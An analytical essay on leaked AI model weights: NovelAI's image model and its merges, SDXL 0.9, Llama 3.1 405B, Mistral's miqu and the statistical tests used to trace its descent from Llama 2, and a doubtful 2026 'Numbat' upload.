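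The OrangeMix models are almost certainly descended from NovelAI's model, because their maker declared it and named the files. Anything V3 is very likely a descendant too, since the people who followed its release agreed that it was, and WarriorMama777 treated it as a close relative of the leaked model when merging. Counterfeit's ancestry is less certain. One OrangeMix recipe subtracts NovelAI's model from Counterfeit 2.5 and then adds the difference, which makes most sense if Counterfeit was built on NovelAI's model. The recipe shows what someone experienced in merging models believed, but comparing the weights would give better evidence. Any count of the leaked model's descendants would be a guess.

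### Takedown notices and complaints

Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, began sending copyright notices while Anything V3 was spreading. In two notices to Google on 12 November 2022, it wrote that notebooks on Colab distributed leaked NovelAI checkpoints. Colab runs code on Google's computers, so people without a graphics card can use it to run a model. Google's complaint form would not accept the address of a Colab notebook, so Anlatan had to give a Google Drive link instead.

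Hugging Face's public collection *takedown-notices* includes a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November. Eight days later, Anlatan (2022) complained to GitHub that a repository's front page linked directly to the leaked software. The repository offered a version for graphics cards with little memory, and its name began with "ImageAI". Sixteen of its 23 copies had names beginning with "NovelAI", which suggests that the owner had renamed the original to make it less conspicuous.

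Before disabling any content, GitHub contacted the owners of at least some of the repositories, gave them a chance to make changes and told them how to contest the notice. GitHub publishes the valid notices it receives, with personal details removed. Anlatan's notice does not mention AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, despite the quarrel in October over hypernetwork code.

Some descendants of the leaked model remained on Hugging Face, whatever the company did in response to its own notice. The OrangeMixs recipes openly listed leaked files, and WarriorMama777 was still adding models to the collection in January 2024.

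Some users tried to enforce Anlatan's rights themselves. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), the user mamoretyosakukenho copied the two Google notices into the discussion page of Anything V3 and warned of a $500,000 fine. Other users asked whether the poster worked for Anlatan and dismissed the complaint as spam. One replied that NovelAI had itself stolen art to train its model.

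The OrangeMixs page attracted similar complaints. In a discussion titled *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, ryuuusyutumodelleaked cited Anlatan's notice to Google, and WarriorMama777 closed the discussion. githubLEAKnovelai argued that the recipes contained a leaked model and that every AbyssOrangeMix therefore violated its licence. On a page for Anything V4.0, crackedNovelailLEAKmodel called the leaked model stolen goods from a hack of GitHub. These accounts have similar names, use the same phrases and show hardly any other activity, so they may belong to one person. Their complaints are therefore weak evidence of wider opposition among users, though the central claim about the OrangeMix recipes was correct.

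### How long the advantage lasted

Anything V3 was arguably better than NovelAI's model within five weeks, but it depended on the leaked weights, so it doesn't mark the end of the lead time.

The obvious independent rival in October 2022 was Waifu Diffusion, a free anime version of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.3, the current release at the time, was clearly behind NovelAI's model. Kev called NovelAI's model a massive improvement on the anime models of the time and attributed this partly to its training on millions of pictures, compared with about 300,000 for Waifu Diffusion.

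On 10 November questianon reported that Waifu Diffusion's developers planned for version 1.4 to replace every existing anime model, including NovelAI's and Anything, and make merges unnecessary. They were going to train it on uncropped pictures of any shape, much as NovelAI had described doing a month earlier, and publish their data and tags. Version 1.4 did not replace the other models. Kev included it in a side-by-side comparison, but recommended Counterfeit and PastelMix to beginners and traced most popular models to NovelAI. By then Kev considered NovelAI's original model dated, mainly compared with the models derived from it.

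In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, a larger open-weight successor to Stable Diffusion that generates images of about one megapixel. NovelAI's leaked model had a standard image size of 512 × 768 pixels, or 0.39 megapixels. Anime versions of SDXL followed, and by early 2024 they included Animagine XL 3.0 and Pony Diffusion V6 XL, both strong enough to draw many users away from the older family. Linaqruf, who hosted the early Hugging Face copy of Anything V3, helped make Animagine. Illustrious XL was released later in 2024.

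The lead time was therefore probably between 9 and 15 months, from October 2022 to somewhere between July 2023 and January 2024. This is a rough estimate based on what people chose to use, and a model can stay popular after better ones appear. Hobbyists had made many LoRAs for the NovelAI family that would not work with SDXL, and SDXL needed a more powerful graphics card. Someone who cared only about the pictures might have been satisfied with an open alternative earlier. But a lead of only a few months seems unlikely, because Waifu Diffusion 1.4, the model that was supposed to end it, failed to win people over.

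### What NovelAI did next

NovelAI kept its service closed and released new models. It launched a model for drawing anthropomorphic animals on 10 November 2022, five weeks after the breach. Its second anime model, V2, used the same architecture as V1 at a higher resolution. According to the anonymous user guide *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, V2 never leaked.

V3, released on 15 November 2023, was a much larger step. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company built it from SDXL, again a model that anyone could download. NovelAI trained it on about 6 million tagged pictures, mostly in anime styles, using 256 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips for a total of roughly 75,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days if all the chips ran together. This was more computing than Stability AI had used to train SDXL itself.

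One of their changes fixed a flaw in how SDXL learned to handle noise. In training, a program mixes a picture *x* with noise *ε*,

*z* = *αx* + *σε*,

where *α* and *σ* set the proportions and *α*² + *σ*² = 1. SDXL's training never quite reached pure noise, so faint traces of the picture, especially its average colour, always remained. The model learned to rely on them. But when a user asks for a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, which contains no such traces. SDXL then assumed a medium average brightness and could not draw a completely black picture on request.

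Training on pure noise was not enough by itself. SDXL's task was to identify the noise, and when the whole input is noise the answer is trivial, so the model learns nothing about the picture. The company changed the quantity that the model had to predict to

*v* = *αε* − *σx*.

With little noise, *σ* is near 0 and *v* is almost the same as *ε*, as before. With pure noise, *α* is 0 and *σ* is 1, so *v* = −*x* and the model has to predict the picture from the prompt. Ossa and colleagues write that training from SDXL's weights under the new scheme produced coherent pictures after about half an hour. They also gave rare tags more weight in training so that common ones would not dominate.

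By the time of their report, V3 was generating 4.8 million pictures a day, and they called it NovelAI's most successful image model yet. The leak may have cost the company subscribers, but it evidently did not ruin the business. The leaked model also had less and less in common with what NovelAI was selling. V3 drew larger pictures and recognised artists' names. According to the user guide, first published in December 2023, models people could run at home would catch up with V3 only if skilled researchers with a lot of money released one for free, or if V3 leaked as well. For V4, the company stopped using public base models and trained its own from scratch. NovelAI now offers V5, which took 268,000 hours to train on B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100.

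On 20 August 2024, more than 22 months after the breach, NovelAI put the weights of V1's full version on Hugging Face. The company had already retired V1 from its website. It also published the curated version and, after V4.5 came out, V2. The official page had 48 likes at an early count, a small fraction of the number OrangeMixs had.

NovelAI's terms for V1 are stricter than those under which the merges circulated. It offers the model for research and personal use under both Stable Diffusion's licence, which permits commercial use, and a Creative Commons licence, which forbids it and requires people who share altered versions to use the same terms. A hobbyist can now rebuild much of AbyssOrangeMix2 from NovelAI's published weights, but cannot grant others the commercial rights that came with the original merge.

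## SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 405B: leaks shortly before a planned release

Stability AI's image model SDXL 0.9 leaked around 6 July 2023, twenty days before the company openly released the finished version. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B leaked one day before its release in July 2024. Hobbyists could have waited for these releases, whereas NovelAI had announced no plan to publish its image model when it leaked.

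### Who already had SDXL 0.9

Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9 in June 2023, after a beta test in which nearly 7,000 people on its chat server made more than 700,000 pictures. Anyone could use the new version on the company's Clipdrop website, and API customers were due to get it on 26 June. The weights were only for researchers, who had to apply through Hugging Face with an academic email address and accept a licence for non-commercial research. Stability AI wanted their feedback before the open release it planned for mid-July. Some testers and model makers outside universities also had early copies, according to a guide from the model-sharing website Civitai (2023).

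So a fairly large group of people had the files, and Stability AI had already published the code for running them. The developer of ComfyUI, a free program for making pictures with diffusion models, goes by comfyanonymous and worked for Stability AI at the time. More than a year later, comfyanonymous told the podcast Latent Space that the company had approved a lot of people with university addresses, and said "of course it's going to leak if you do that".

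### What a leaked copy offered

SDXL 0.9 was a large improvement on the models people could already download. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 890 million weights and normally generates images of 512 × 512 pixels. SDXL's base model has 3.5 billion weights and generates images of 1,024 × 1,024, four times as many pixels. Stability AI had published a second generation of Stable Diffusion in between, but comfyanonymous said most users ignored it because it improved too little on version 1.5.

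SDXL consisted of two models, a base model and a refiner. The base model turned noise into a nearly finished picture, and the refiner removed the little noise that remained and added fine detail. According to comfyanonymous, Stability AI had trained two models that it meant to publish, then noticed in testing that running one after the other gave better pictures. People with the leaked files could use both models or only the base model, and most users later forgot about the refiner.

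The base model and the refiner together have 6.6 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the base model takes up about 7 gigabytes and the refiner about 6. Stability AI said that a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory was enough, but this is true only if the program doesn't keep both models on the card at once, which became important for ComfyUI.

Anyone could already make pictures with SDXL 0.9 on Clipdrop, so the leak mainly let people run it on their own computers and train it further. They had to start almost from nothing because SDXL compresses pictures differently from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and hobbyists couldn't merge it with the anime models they had spent nine months building.

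### Takedowns, fake files and an early opening

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the leaked model. In *Legal issue(s)*, multimodalart, acting for Hugging Face's staff, told a user that the site would make a repository private until the leaked model was gone, but that the user could keep the other models in it. The user deleted the SDXL folder, and multimodalart closed the case. Removing the folder was simpler than removing models derived from NovelAI's, because the files were direct copies and the owner cooperated, but it did not affect the torrents.

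Civitai had uploaded SDXL 0.9 to its site but kept the files closed until Stability AI gave permission. It also warned that people were passing off malicious files as SDXL, though it did not mention any victims. Stability AI was distributing the model only in the safetensors format, which stores weights without code, so Civitai told users never to open a suspicious file in the older .ckpt format, which can contain code. Leaks make this kind of fraud easier because many people want the file urgently, and those without approved access have no official copy to compare it with.

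On 9 July, about three days after the leak, Civitai noticed that Stability AI had opened the official 0.9 download to everyone. Two days later the company required applications again, but accepted all of them. Civitai found no announcement from Stability AI, so the company's reasons are unclear. It may have seen little point in restricting files already on torrent sites, or somebody may have changed a setting by mistake.

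The lead time was therefore only about three days for anyone willing to accept a research licence. SDXL 1.0 was openly released on 26 July (SiliconANGLE, 2023) under a licence that allows commercial use. Businesses still had to wait the full twenty days for that release, because the leaked copy came with no commercial rights either.

Few people had a reason to keep version 0.9 after that. Stability AI said in *Announcing SDXL 1.0* that it had improved the model since 0.9, and that people preferred 1.0's pictures to those of other open models in outside tests and several weeks of votes on its chat server. The model card on Microsoft Azure charts user preferences for 1.0 against 0.9 and older versions of Stable Diffusion, and describes the new base model as significantly better than its predecessors. These are the developer's own comparisons, but 1.0 was also free and had better terms.

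### What people made in twenty days

There is little sign that the leak produced any important models. One early project, *waifu-diffusion-xl* on Hugging Face, was an SDXL version of Waifu Diffusion, the free anime model that had failed to catch up with NovelAI's. The project's developers fine-tuned SDXL 0.9 using 15,000 picture ratings from volunteers. They described 0.9 as a "research preview", and the project's history shows that hakurei (2023) started the repository on 2 July, several days before the leak, so they probably had authorised access.

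*LoRA DreamBooth*, by another user, sayakpaul, is a LoRA that teaches SDXL 0.9 to draw one particular dog. Its stated base is a copy of 0.9 on Hugging Face, and it uses Stability AI's research licence, so it probably wasn't trained on the leaked weights either. Other people may well have trained add-ons on leaked copies, but they would have had good reason not to say so.

LoRAs trained on 0.9 also might not work with 1.0. To load, a LoRA needs the layers it alters to have the same shape in the new version. Stability AI reported the same number of weights for both versions, which suggests that the files would load. How well they would work is harder to predict, because training fits a LoRA to one set of weights. On 1.0 it might have a weaker effect or distort the picture, and the risk grows the more the two versions' weights differ.

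Users could not know in advance how much 1.0 would differ from 0.9. Stability AI had told Civitai that the release then planned for 18 July might be something between the two, and Civitai complained that the information changed daily. It was sensible to treat a 0.9 LoRA as practice, because its maker could keep the training pictures and captions, which take the most human effort, and train again on 1.0. Retraining also solved the licensing problem, since an add-on published under the 0.9 research licence was not for commercial use.

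### Did the leak make ComfyUI popular?

The most likely lasting effect is the spread of ComfyUI. Most hobbyists in early 2023 used AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, which offers a form with a box for the prompt. ComfyUI shows each stage of image generation as a block and lets the user connect the blocks, which makes it easy to pass a picture from one model to another. Its developer, comfyanonymous, first released it on 16 January 2023. Stability AI hired the developer in June because it wanted to test the base model and refiner together.

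comfyanonymous added support for SDXL as soon as the research code was public. When the weights leaked, ComfyUI was the only program in which people could easily run them, and its user numbers grew. The developer fixed some of the problems they reported. Then 1.0 came out, and AUTOMATIC1111's hurried support for it used so much memory that, according to comfyanonymous, most people with ordinary graphics cards could not run it. They switched to ComfyUI "because people had no choice".

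This is a developer's account of a rival program's failings, but it is specific and fits the memory requirements, and in it the leak plays a minor part. ComfyUI had already attracted a burst of attention in March, when a YouTuber made a video about it. Stability AI opened 0.9 to everyone within days of the leak, and an official ComfyUI setup for SDXL followed on 10 July. Most of the people who switched did so after 1.0, because of a memory problem they would have had even without the leak. The leak probably brought ComfyUI some users a few days early and helped its developer find bugs before most users arrived. That also helped Stability AI, since many of its users relied on ComfyUI once 1.0 was out.

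### Llama 3.1 405B, one day early

At its release, Llama 3.1 405B ranked second of 67 models and tied with OpenAI's GPT-4o on Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It is useful here as an extreme case because it was a very strong model, not a mid-tier one, and it leaked very shortly before its planned release.

The Llama 3.1 405B weights appeared online on 22 July 2024. *Llama 3.1 Leaks* (2024), from AI News, a newsletter that uses AI to summarise chat channels, reported that someone had accidentally made a Hugging Face repository public too early. Test results and the model's description were also circulating. By the time Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) covered the story, the repository was gone from Hugging Face, but a torrent was available. The article raised the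 possibility that Meta had leaked the model deliberately, since the original LLaMA had also leaked, but offered no evidence. Meta had little to gain from a leak the day before its announcement.

Wallstreetcn gave the size of the files as 763.84 "G", while GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put it at almost 820 gigabytes. Both are right because computers often count a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes, about 7% more than a billion. By that count, 763.84 gigabytes is about 820 billion bytes, close to the 810 billion expected from 405 billion weights at 2 bytes each.

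Wallstreetcn reported a download speed of about 14 megabytes per second. At that speed, the files take around 16 hours to download, so someone who started on the evening of 22 July would have finished on the day Meta published the model.

Running it was even harder. The table shows how much memory the weights alone need, and how many 24-gigabyte gaming cards would hold them.

| Bits per weight | Memory | 24-gigabyte cards |
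|--|--|--|
| 16 | 810 GB | 34 |
| 8 | 405 GB | 17 |
| 4 | 203 GB | 9 |
| 2 | 101 GB | 5 |

Users in the channels that AI News followed worked out much the same figures and concluded that the model was impractical to run at home, even on a server with several GPUs. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* quotes Meta explaining that it reduced the weights to 8 bits so that the model would fit on a single data-centre server. People could have rented such a server, but they would have had to copy the files to it and get the software working, and would have gained only a few hours.

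The leaked files were also only for the base version, which continues text but has not been trained further to follow instructions. Users had to wait for the instruction-following version, which Meta released the next day with the rest of the family, under a licence that for the first time let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models. The leak therefore gave people very little time to use the model before its official release.

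### When a short lead time matters

A leak a few days before a release can give people time to fix software, test prompts and prepare training data, as some SDXL users did. It has little effect on what people can do a month later, because by then everyone has the published model, usually in a better version. Harm is possible in the meantime, but someone who wanted to misuse SDXL could have waited three weeks and used 1.0. An early leak matters more to a company that sells early access, as the makers of Illustrious XL later did.

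A leak's lead time is short only if the developer does release the model. SDXL 1.0 slipped from 18 July to 26 July, and a company that finds a serious problem may postpone a release for much longer or cancel it. In an example from inside Stability AI, comfyanonymous said that Stable Cascade, a later image model, was ready about three months before its public release but stayed in red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. A leak at the start of that period would have given users a version that the testers had not finished checking, up to three months before the release. If the testers had then found a reason to withhold the model, the company could no longer have done so.

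## The miqu leak of January 2024 and how the model was identified

Around 28 January 2024, an account named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, wrote that it was an old Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Until then, outsiders had to guess its origin from the files, because Mistral had not announced a release of the model and there was no official version to compare it with.

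### The upload

The account offered three quantized files and no 16-bit original. The page for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* lists a 2-bit file of 25.5 gigabytes, a 4-bit file of 41.4 and a 5-bit file of 48.8. Someone with two 24-gigabyte gaming cards could run the 4-bit version with a little room to spare. Hugging Face's *Create README.md* preserves the first version of the 17-line description that came with the files. In it, the uploader called miqu the "first model in the potential series", told users to write prompts in Mistral's format, and warned them not to change the setting that controls how the model tracks word positions.

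The same day, an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to the files. VentureBeat suggested this might be the person who had uploaded them. People who tried the model soon posted its high test scores on X and argued for three days about where it came from.

### Clues to its origin

The name was the most obvious clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Second State, a software company, made the same guess on its blog and also cited the prompt format.

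A prompt format is the set of markers that separate a user's questions from the model's answers. Developers choose one when they train a model for conversation, and the model works best when users follow it. The uploader labeled miqu's format "Mistral", but this was weak evidence of the model's origin, because anyone could have written that label and the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 use nearly the same markers.

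Miqu had the same layer structure as Llama 2 70B, which suggested a link to Meta. Mistral's two published models were the much smaller Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which splits its work among several sub-networks. But the match with Llama did not prove that miqu contained Meta's weights, because architectures are easy to copy and other groups have trained models from scratch using Llama's.

The position setting suggested that miqu was more than a lightly modified Llama 2. Models of this type mark a token's place in the text by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys. For the token at position *m*, pair *i* turns through an angle of

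*m* × *b*^(−2*i*/*d*),

where *d* is the length of the list and *b* is a fixed base. A larger *b* slows the rotation, which helps the model tell distant positions apart in a long text. Meta had trained Llama 2 on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The uploader wrote that miqu used a high base and had seen 32,000, so if it did descend from Llama 2, somebody had given it a good deal of further training. Mistral had built Mixtral for the same length.

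Users also noticed that miqu's answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral then offered only through its API, though miqu seemed somewhat worse at hard problems. *CodeLLama 70B beats GPT4 on HumanEval*, an issue of the newsletter AI News from that week, summarises a debate over whether miqu was Mistral Medium or a fine-tuned Llama 2. Similar style can't settle the question, because a developer without access to a model's weights can still imitate its style by training another model on its answers.

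Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. The company's own publicity had encouraged this kind of speculation. Willison's *Mixtral of experts* describes how it released Mixtral in December 2023 by posting a torrent link with no explanation, then published a proper description three days later.

### Mistral asks for credit

Mensch ended most of the guessing on 31 January. He wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The company had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as its full computing cluster was available, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the retraining on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in late September 2023. Meta had published Llama 2 in July, so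 the retraining took at most about ten weeks, and the model was four months old when it leaked.

Mistral had evidently handed over the weights themselves, which some businesses want so that confidential data stays on their own machines. One person with legitimate access to a copy uploaded it or gave it to someone who did, so the leak required no break-in.

Mensch then opened a pull request on the model's Hugging Face page, titled "Might consider attribution", which proposed an edit to the model's description. A page's owner can accept such a request with a click, and miqudev did. News reports treated it as only a joking comment. The later description in Hugging Face's *miqu 70b* has the words "Leaked from" above a large Mistral logo drawn in text characters, which is almost certainly Mensch's edit.

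Mensch did not ask for the files to be removed, and they were still on the site about a year later. Anlatan had responded to the NovelAI leak with copyright notices, but it was selling the model that had leaked. Mistral had newer models to sell, so it had less reason to act over an old one.

A takedown would also have achieved little, because copies would have stayed in circulation. In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked the site to remove miqu out of respect for Mistral's contributions, and warned that tolerating the leak would discourage other companies from publishing models. Several people replied that they would re-upload the files or share them by torrent. Others had already converted the model to 16 bits and posted the result. A legal campaign would have annoyed the hobbyists and developers whose goodwill Mistral had earned with its open-weight models.

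Attribution turned the leak into advertising for Mistral. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, which describes an enlarged version of the model, credits Mistral as the source of the "original (unreleased) model" and urges readers to use the company's "newer, better, official models". Mensch never explained the decision, so these motives are inferences, though they fit the circumstances well.

In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, some users pressed Mensch to release the full-precision weights now that the secret was out. One angry commenter replied that miqu was stolen, that Mistral might have had good reasons to withhold an early-access model, and that people who made such demands were why developers stopped sharing their work. Mensch's request for credit was not a licence, so anyone who built on miqu did so without permission, even if Mistral seemed unlikely to object.

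### Comparing miqu with Llama 2

Mensch's phrase "retrained from Llama 2" most naturally means that Mistral continued training Meta's weights, but it could also mean that Mistral reused the architecture and trained new weights from scratch. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that distinguishes the two and applies it to miqu, among other models.

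Their test exploits the arbitrary order of the units in a layer, which also makes unrelated models hard to merge. The random numbers that fill a network before training determine this order, so the units of two separately trained models don't line up, even if the models learned from the same data. If one model is a continuation of the other, each unit still corresponds to the unit in the same position.

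For each layer, the test takes a table of weights in which every row belongs to one unit. It measures how similar each row in the first model is to each row in the second, and finds the one-to-one pairing of rows with the greatest total similarity. Then it checks how far the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(*π*(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)),

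where *h* is the number of units and *π*(*i*) is the unit in the second model that the test pairs with unit *i* in the first.

If a layer has five units and the test pairs units 1 to 5 with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, only the last two are out of place. The squared differences add up to 2, and *r* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the test pairs them with 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and *r* = −0.3. Five units are too few to prove much, but each such layer of Llama 2 70B has 28,672, enough that a correlation of just 0.05 would arise by chance about once in 10¹⁷ tries.

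The test converts each layer's correlation into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated. It combines the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

*X* = −2 Σ ln *p*ₗ,

where *p*ₗ is the p-value for layer *l*. With Llama 2 70B's 80 layers, *X* should be around 160 for unrelated models. If every layer had a p-value of 0.01, *X* would be 737, so moderate evidence in each layer adds up to overwhelming evidence for the whole model.

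| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value |
|--|--|
| miqu-1-70b | about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

The p-value reported for miqu is the smallest number the computer's format can represent, so the true value is even smaller. The other two models have the same architecture as Llama 2 70B but showed no sign of common ancestry with it. Miqu therefore contains weights that descend from Meta's, which means Mistral did more than borrow the architecture.

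Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on all 210 pairs among 21 smaller models whose histories were public, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta had used for Llama 2. Heavy retraining of the kind Mensch described would not have hidden the relationship, and quantization did not hide it in miqu's case.

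They also checked whether comparing outputs would have been enough. They measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed, and CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two unrelated models did. This is a good reason to distrust the early arguments based on the style of miqu's answers.

The result doesn't show who did the retraining. The evidence for that is still Mensch's word, supported by the prompt format and the resemblance to Mistral Medium. But Mensch had little reason to claim another company's model, and the part of his statement that outsiders could check was true.

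Anyone who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units after training, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues devised a second version for this. Each unit in these layers has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and the model multiplies their results together, so anyone who shuffles the units must move both sets in the same way or the model breaks. The second version pairs units between the two models once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs, then checks whether the pairings agree. It still worked when the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones, and it can find single layers copied from another model. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but no mathematical proof guarantees that they always will.

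Both versions require the weights. A developer that suspects a rival's online service runs on its model usually can't get them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers another approach, based on the fact that language models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. A developer that recorded the order of its training data can check whether the suspect model's memory follows the same order. This works without any mark planted in advance, but it requires either a great many tokens from the suspect model or retraining several comparison models, and outsiders can't repeat it unless the developer discloses its data.

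### The watermark

Mensch mentioned in passing that Mistral had watermarked the leaked version, but did not explain how. A watermark could be a pattern of tiny changes to the weights, different for each customer, so that Mistral could trace any copy to the customer who received it. It could also be a trained response, such as a fixed phrase that the model gives to a secret prompt.

Some watermarks work on generated text instead, by making certain words appear slightly more often than chance. The software that runs the model usually adds these watermarks, so they would disappear if someone ran the weights with different software. A note in the file's header is simpler, but anyone can delete it.

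Mistral quickly identified the leaker as an employee of a customer, which suggests that it had marked each customer's copy differently. However, the company may have traced the leak another way, for instance because only one customer had received that file.

In the discussion of Mensch's edit, users asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantizing the model. The only reply came from another user, who said that Mistral had given its partners an already quantized version and that the leaker might have made the smaller files from it. Quantizing can remove a watermark because rounding can erase small changes to the weights. With a scale of 0.1, weights of 0.37 and 0.38 are both stored as 4, so a watermark that depended on the difference would be lost. It isn't publicly known whether Mistral's watermark survived in the 2-bit and 4-bit files, or in the models that people later derived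 from miqu.

### How good was miqu?

The most widely shared score came from EQ-Bench, a test in which a model judges how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. On 30 January a user called N8 Programs reported that the 4-bit file had scored 83.5 on a home computer, ahead of Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. *miqu-1-70b*, a page from AI News, gives the score as 84.5.

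N8 Programs defended the choice of test by noting that EQ-Bench scores correlate closely with those on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. But individual models can be exceptions, and miqu was less impressive on MMLU itself. AI News reported a score of 74. *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a page from the model-hosting company Featherless, lists a public leaderboard score of 75.49 for a 16-bit reconversion of the leaked file. OpenAI had reported 86.4 for GPT-4 ten months earlier. The same reconversion scored 67.70 on grade-school mathematics. Heavy quantization hurt that kind of task most in Kurt's tests, so Mistral's original may have been somewhat better.

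Hands-on comparisons gave mixed results. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral in most early community tests and beat Mistral Medium in some. TechBriefly described a test in which miqu did worse than Mixtral. Miqu correctly answered 17 of 18 multiple-choice questions from German data-protection exams but ignored an instruction to reply only "OK" when given information. Mixtral, GPT-4 and two large hobbyist models, Goliath 120B and Tess-XL, got all 18 right and followed the instruction.

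A difference of one question in 18 means almost nothing, because a model that answers each such question correctly 95% of the time would get all 18 right in about 40% of attempts and exactly 17 in about 38%. In the other early tests, people ran different files with different settings, often only once, and nobody outside Mistral knew whether the test questions had been in the training data. The scores show that miqu was among the best models a person could then run at home, but they can't support a ranking against Mistral Medium. Talk of GPT-4-level performance rested mainly on a single test of emotional judgement.

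AI News went further than the evidence when it wrote that Mensch had confirmed miqu's results and that the model was an early version of Mistral Medium. In his statement on X, Mensch confirmed where the model came from but did not mention scores or Mistral Medium. Miqu and Mistral Medium may well be related, given how alike their answers were, but nobody outside Mistral can compare the weights.

### Numbat, a claim that nobody has authenticated

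A more recent upload had much weaker evidence behind it. In November 2026 an anonymous Hugging Face account presented a set of files as an unfinished checkpoint of Anthropic's next large model, which would make it a leak of a frontier model. In *numbat*, burner22 claimed that the model had about 14 trillion weights, stored in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. The uploader answered "Yes" to "is it real" in the page's list of questions, but refused to say where the model came from. Other users said it was probably fake.

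The uploader argued mainly that "numbat" appears as the codename of an unreleased model in the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. That accident exposed no weights, as Fortune (2026) reported, and anyone could have taken the name from the code in the months before the upload. The uploader also argued that the architecture was what one would expect of such a model, but someone making a fake with the same expectations could have chosen the same architecture.

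The remaining arguments were about the files' consistency, and the sizes are consistent. The 4-bit format the uploader named adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which averages 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, 7.72 terabytes holds about 13.7 trillion weights. But a program could fill files of exactly this size and format with random numbers.

Anyone with two gaming graphics cards could confirm in an evening that miqu worked. Hardly anyone can try Numbat, because just holding its weights takes about 85 specialised data-centre chips, by burner22's own estimate. Following the loading instructions also runs code from the upload on the user's computer, which is unwise when the uploader is anonymous.

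Simpler checks could expose a crude fake. In a trained language model, words with related meanings are represented by similar lists of numbers, and random data would lack this pattern. If the uploader had padded the files with layers from an open-weight model, the second version of Zhu and colleagues' test might detect them. These tests could not show that the files came from Anthropic, because Anthropic, unlike Meta with Llama 2, has never published weights to compare them with. Anthropic could check the files against its own checkpoints. The dispute has no known resolution, but based on the evidence the uploader offered, Numbat is more likely a hoax than a leak.

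## What people built from miqu and how soon open models matched it

Two days after miqu leaked, a user converted it into the format that training software uses. Hobbyists then made dozens of fine-tuned versions, merges and enlarged models from it, many of them for fiction and role-play. Openly released models matched miqu on general tests in April 2024, about ten weeks after the leak, but the most popular model built from miqu was still getting thousands of downloads a month in October 2025.

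### Converting the files back to 16 bits

The leaked files were in llama.cpp's quantized format, which let people chat with the model, but the common programs for fine-tuning and merging were built for 16-bit weights in PyTorch format. On 30 January 2024, a day before Mensch's statement, a user called 152334H published a 16-bit copy on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b-sf.

152334H converted the 5-bit file, the most precise of the three, for use in PyTorch. Such a conversion uses the stored scales to work out each weight, writes it as a 16-bit number, and rearranges the tables of weights. The last step is easy to get wrong because llama.cpp and the standard PyTorch code keep the rows of some tables in different orders. They do this because they pair up the numbers differently when they rotate queries and keys to mark a token's position. Copying the rows unchanged garbles the position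 information. An earlier conversion by another user may have had this fault. 152334H described the new copy's shapes as "rotated less wrongly", and distantquant, in *Improved quant*, recommended it on the same grounds.

As with any quantized file, the conversion does not restore the lost precision. Suppose Mistral's original weight was 0.1337, and the 5-bit format allowed only multiples of 0.02 in that part of the file. Quantizing stored the weight as 7, which the converter turns into 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. A 16-bit number can take about 160 values between 0.13 and 0.15, and quantizing would have stored all of them as 7, so the converter cannot recover the original value and the error of 0.0063 remains.

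The extra bits are still useful for later changes. If fine-tuning lowers this weight by 0.003, a 16-bit file can record the new value of 0.137, whereas the 5-bit grid would round it back to 0.14. Training doesn't need the original digits, because it can start from any working model and adjust it to reduce errors on new examples. Merging needs only weights that a program can average. A commenter on Hugging Face noted under Mensch's proposed edit that the converted files were 16-bit weights and "you can train on them".

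152334H compared the two versions by asking each for a flowery description of a catgirl. The first 22 words were identical, and then the texts diverged. Rounding could explain this even if the conversion was correct. Two programs round their intermediate results slightly differently, and when two next words are almost equally likely, that can change which one is chosen and everything after it.

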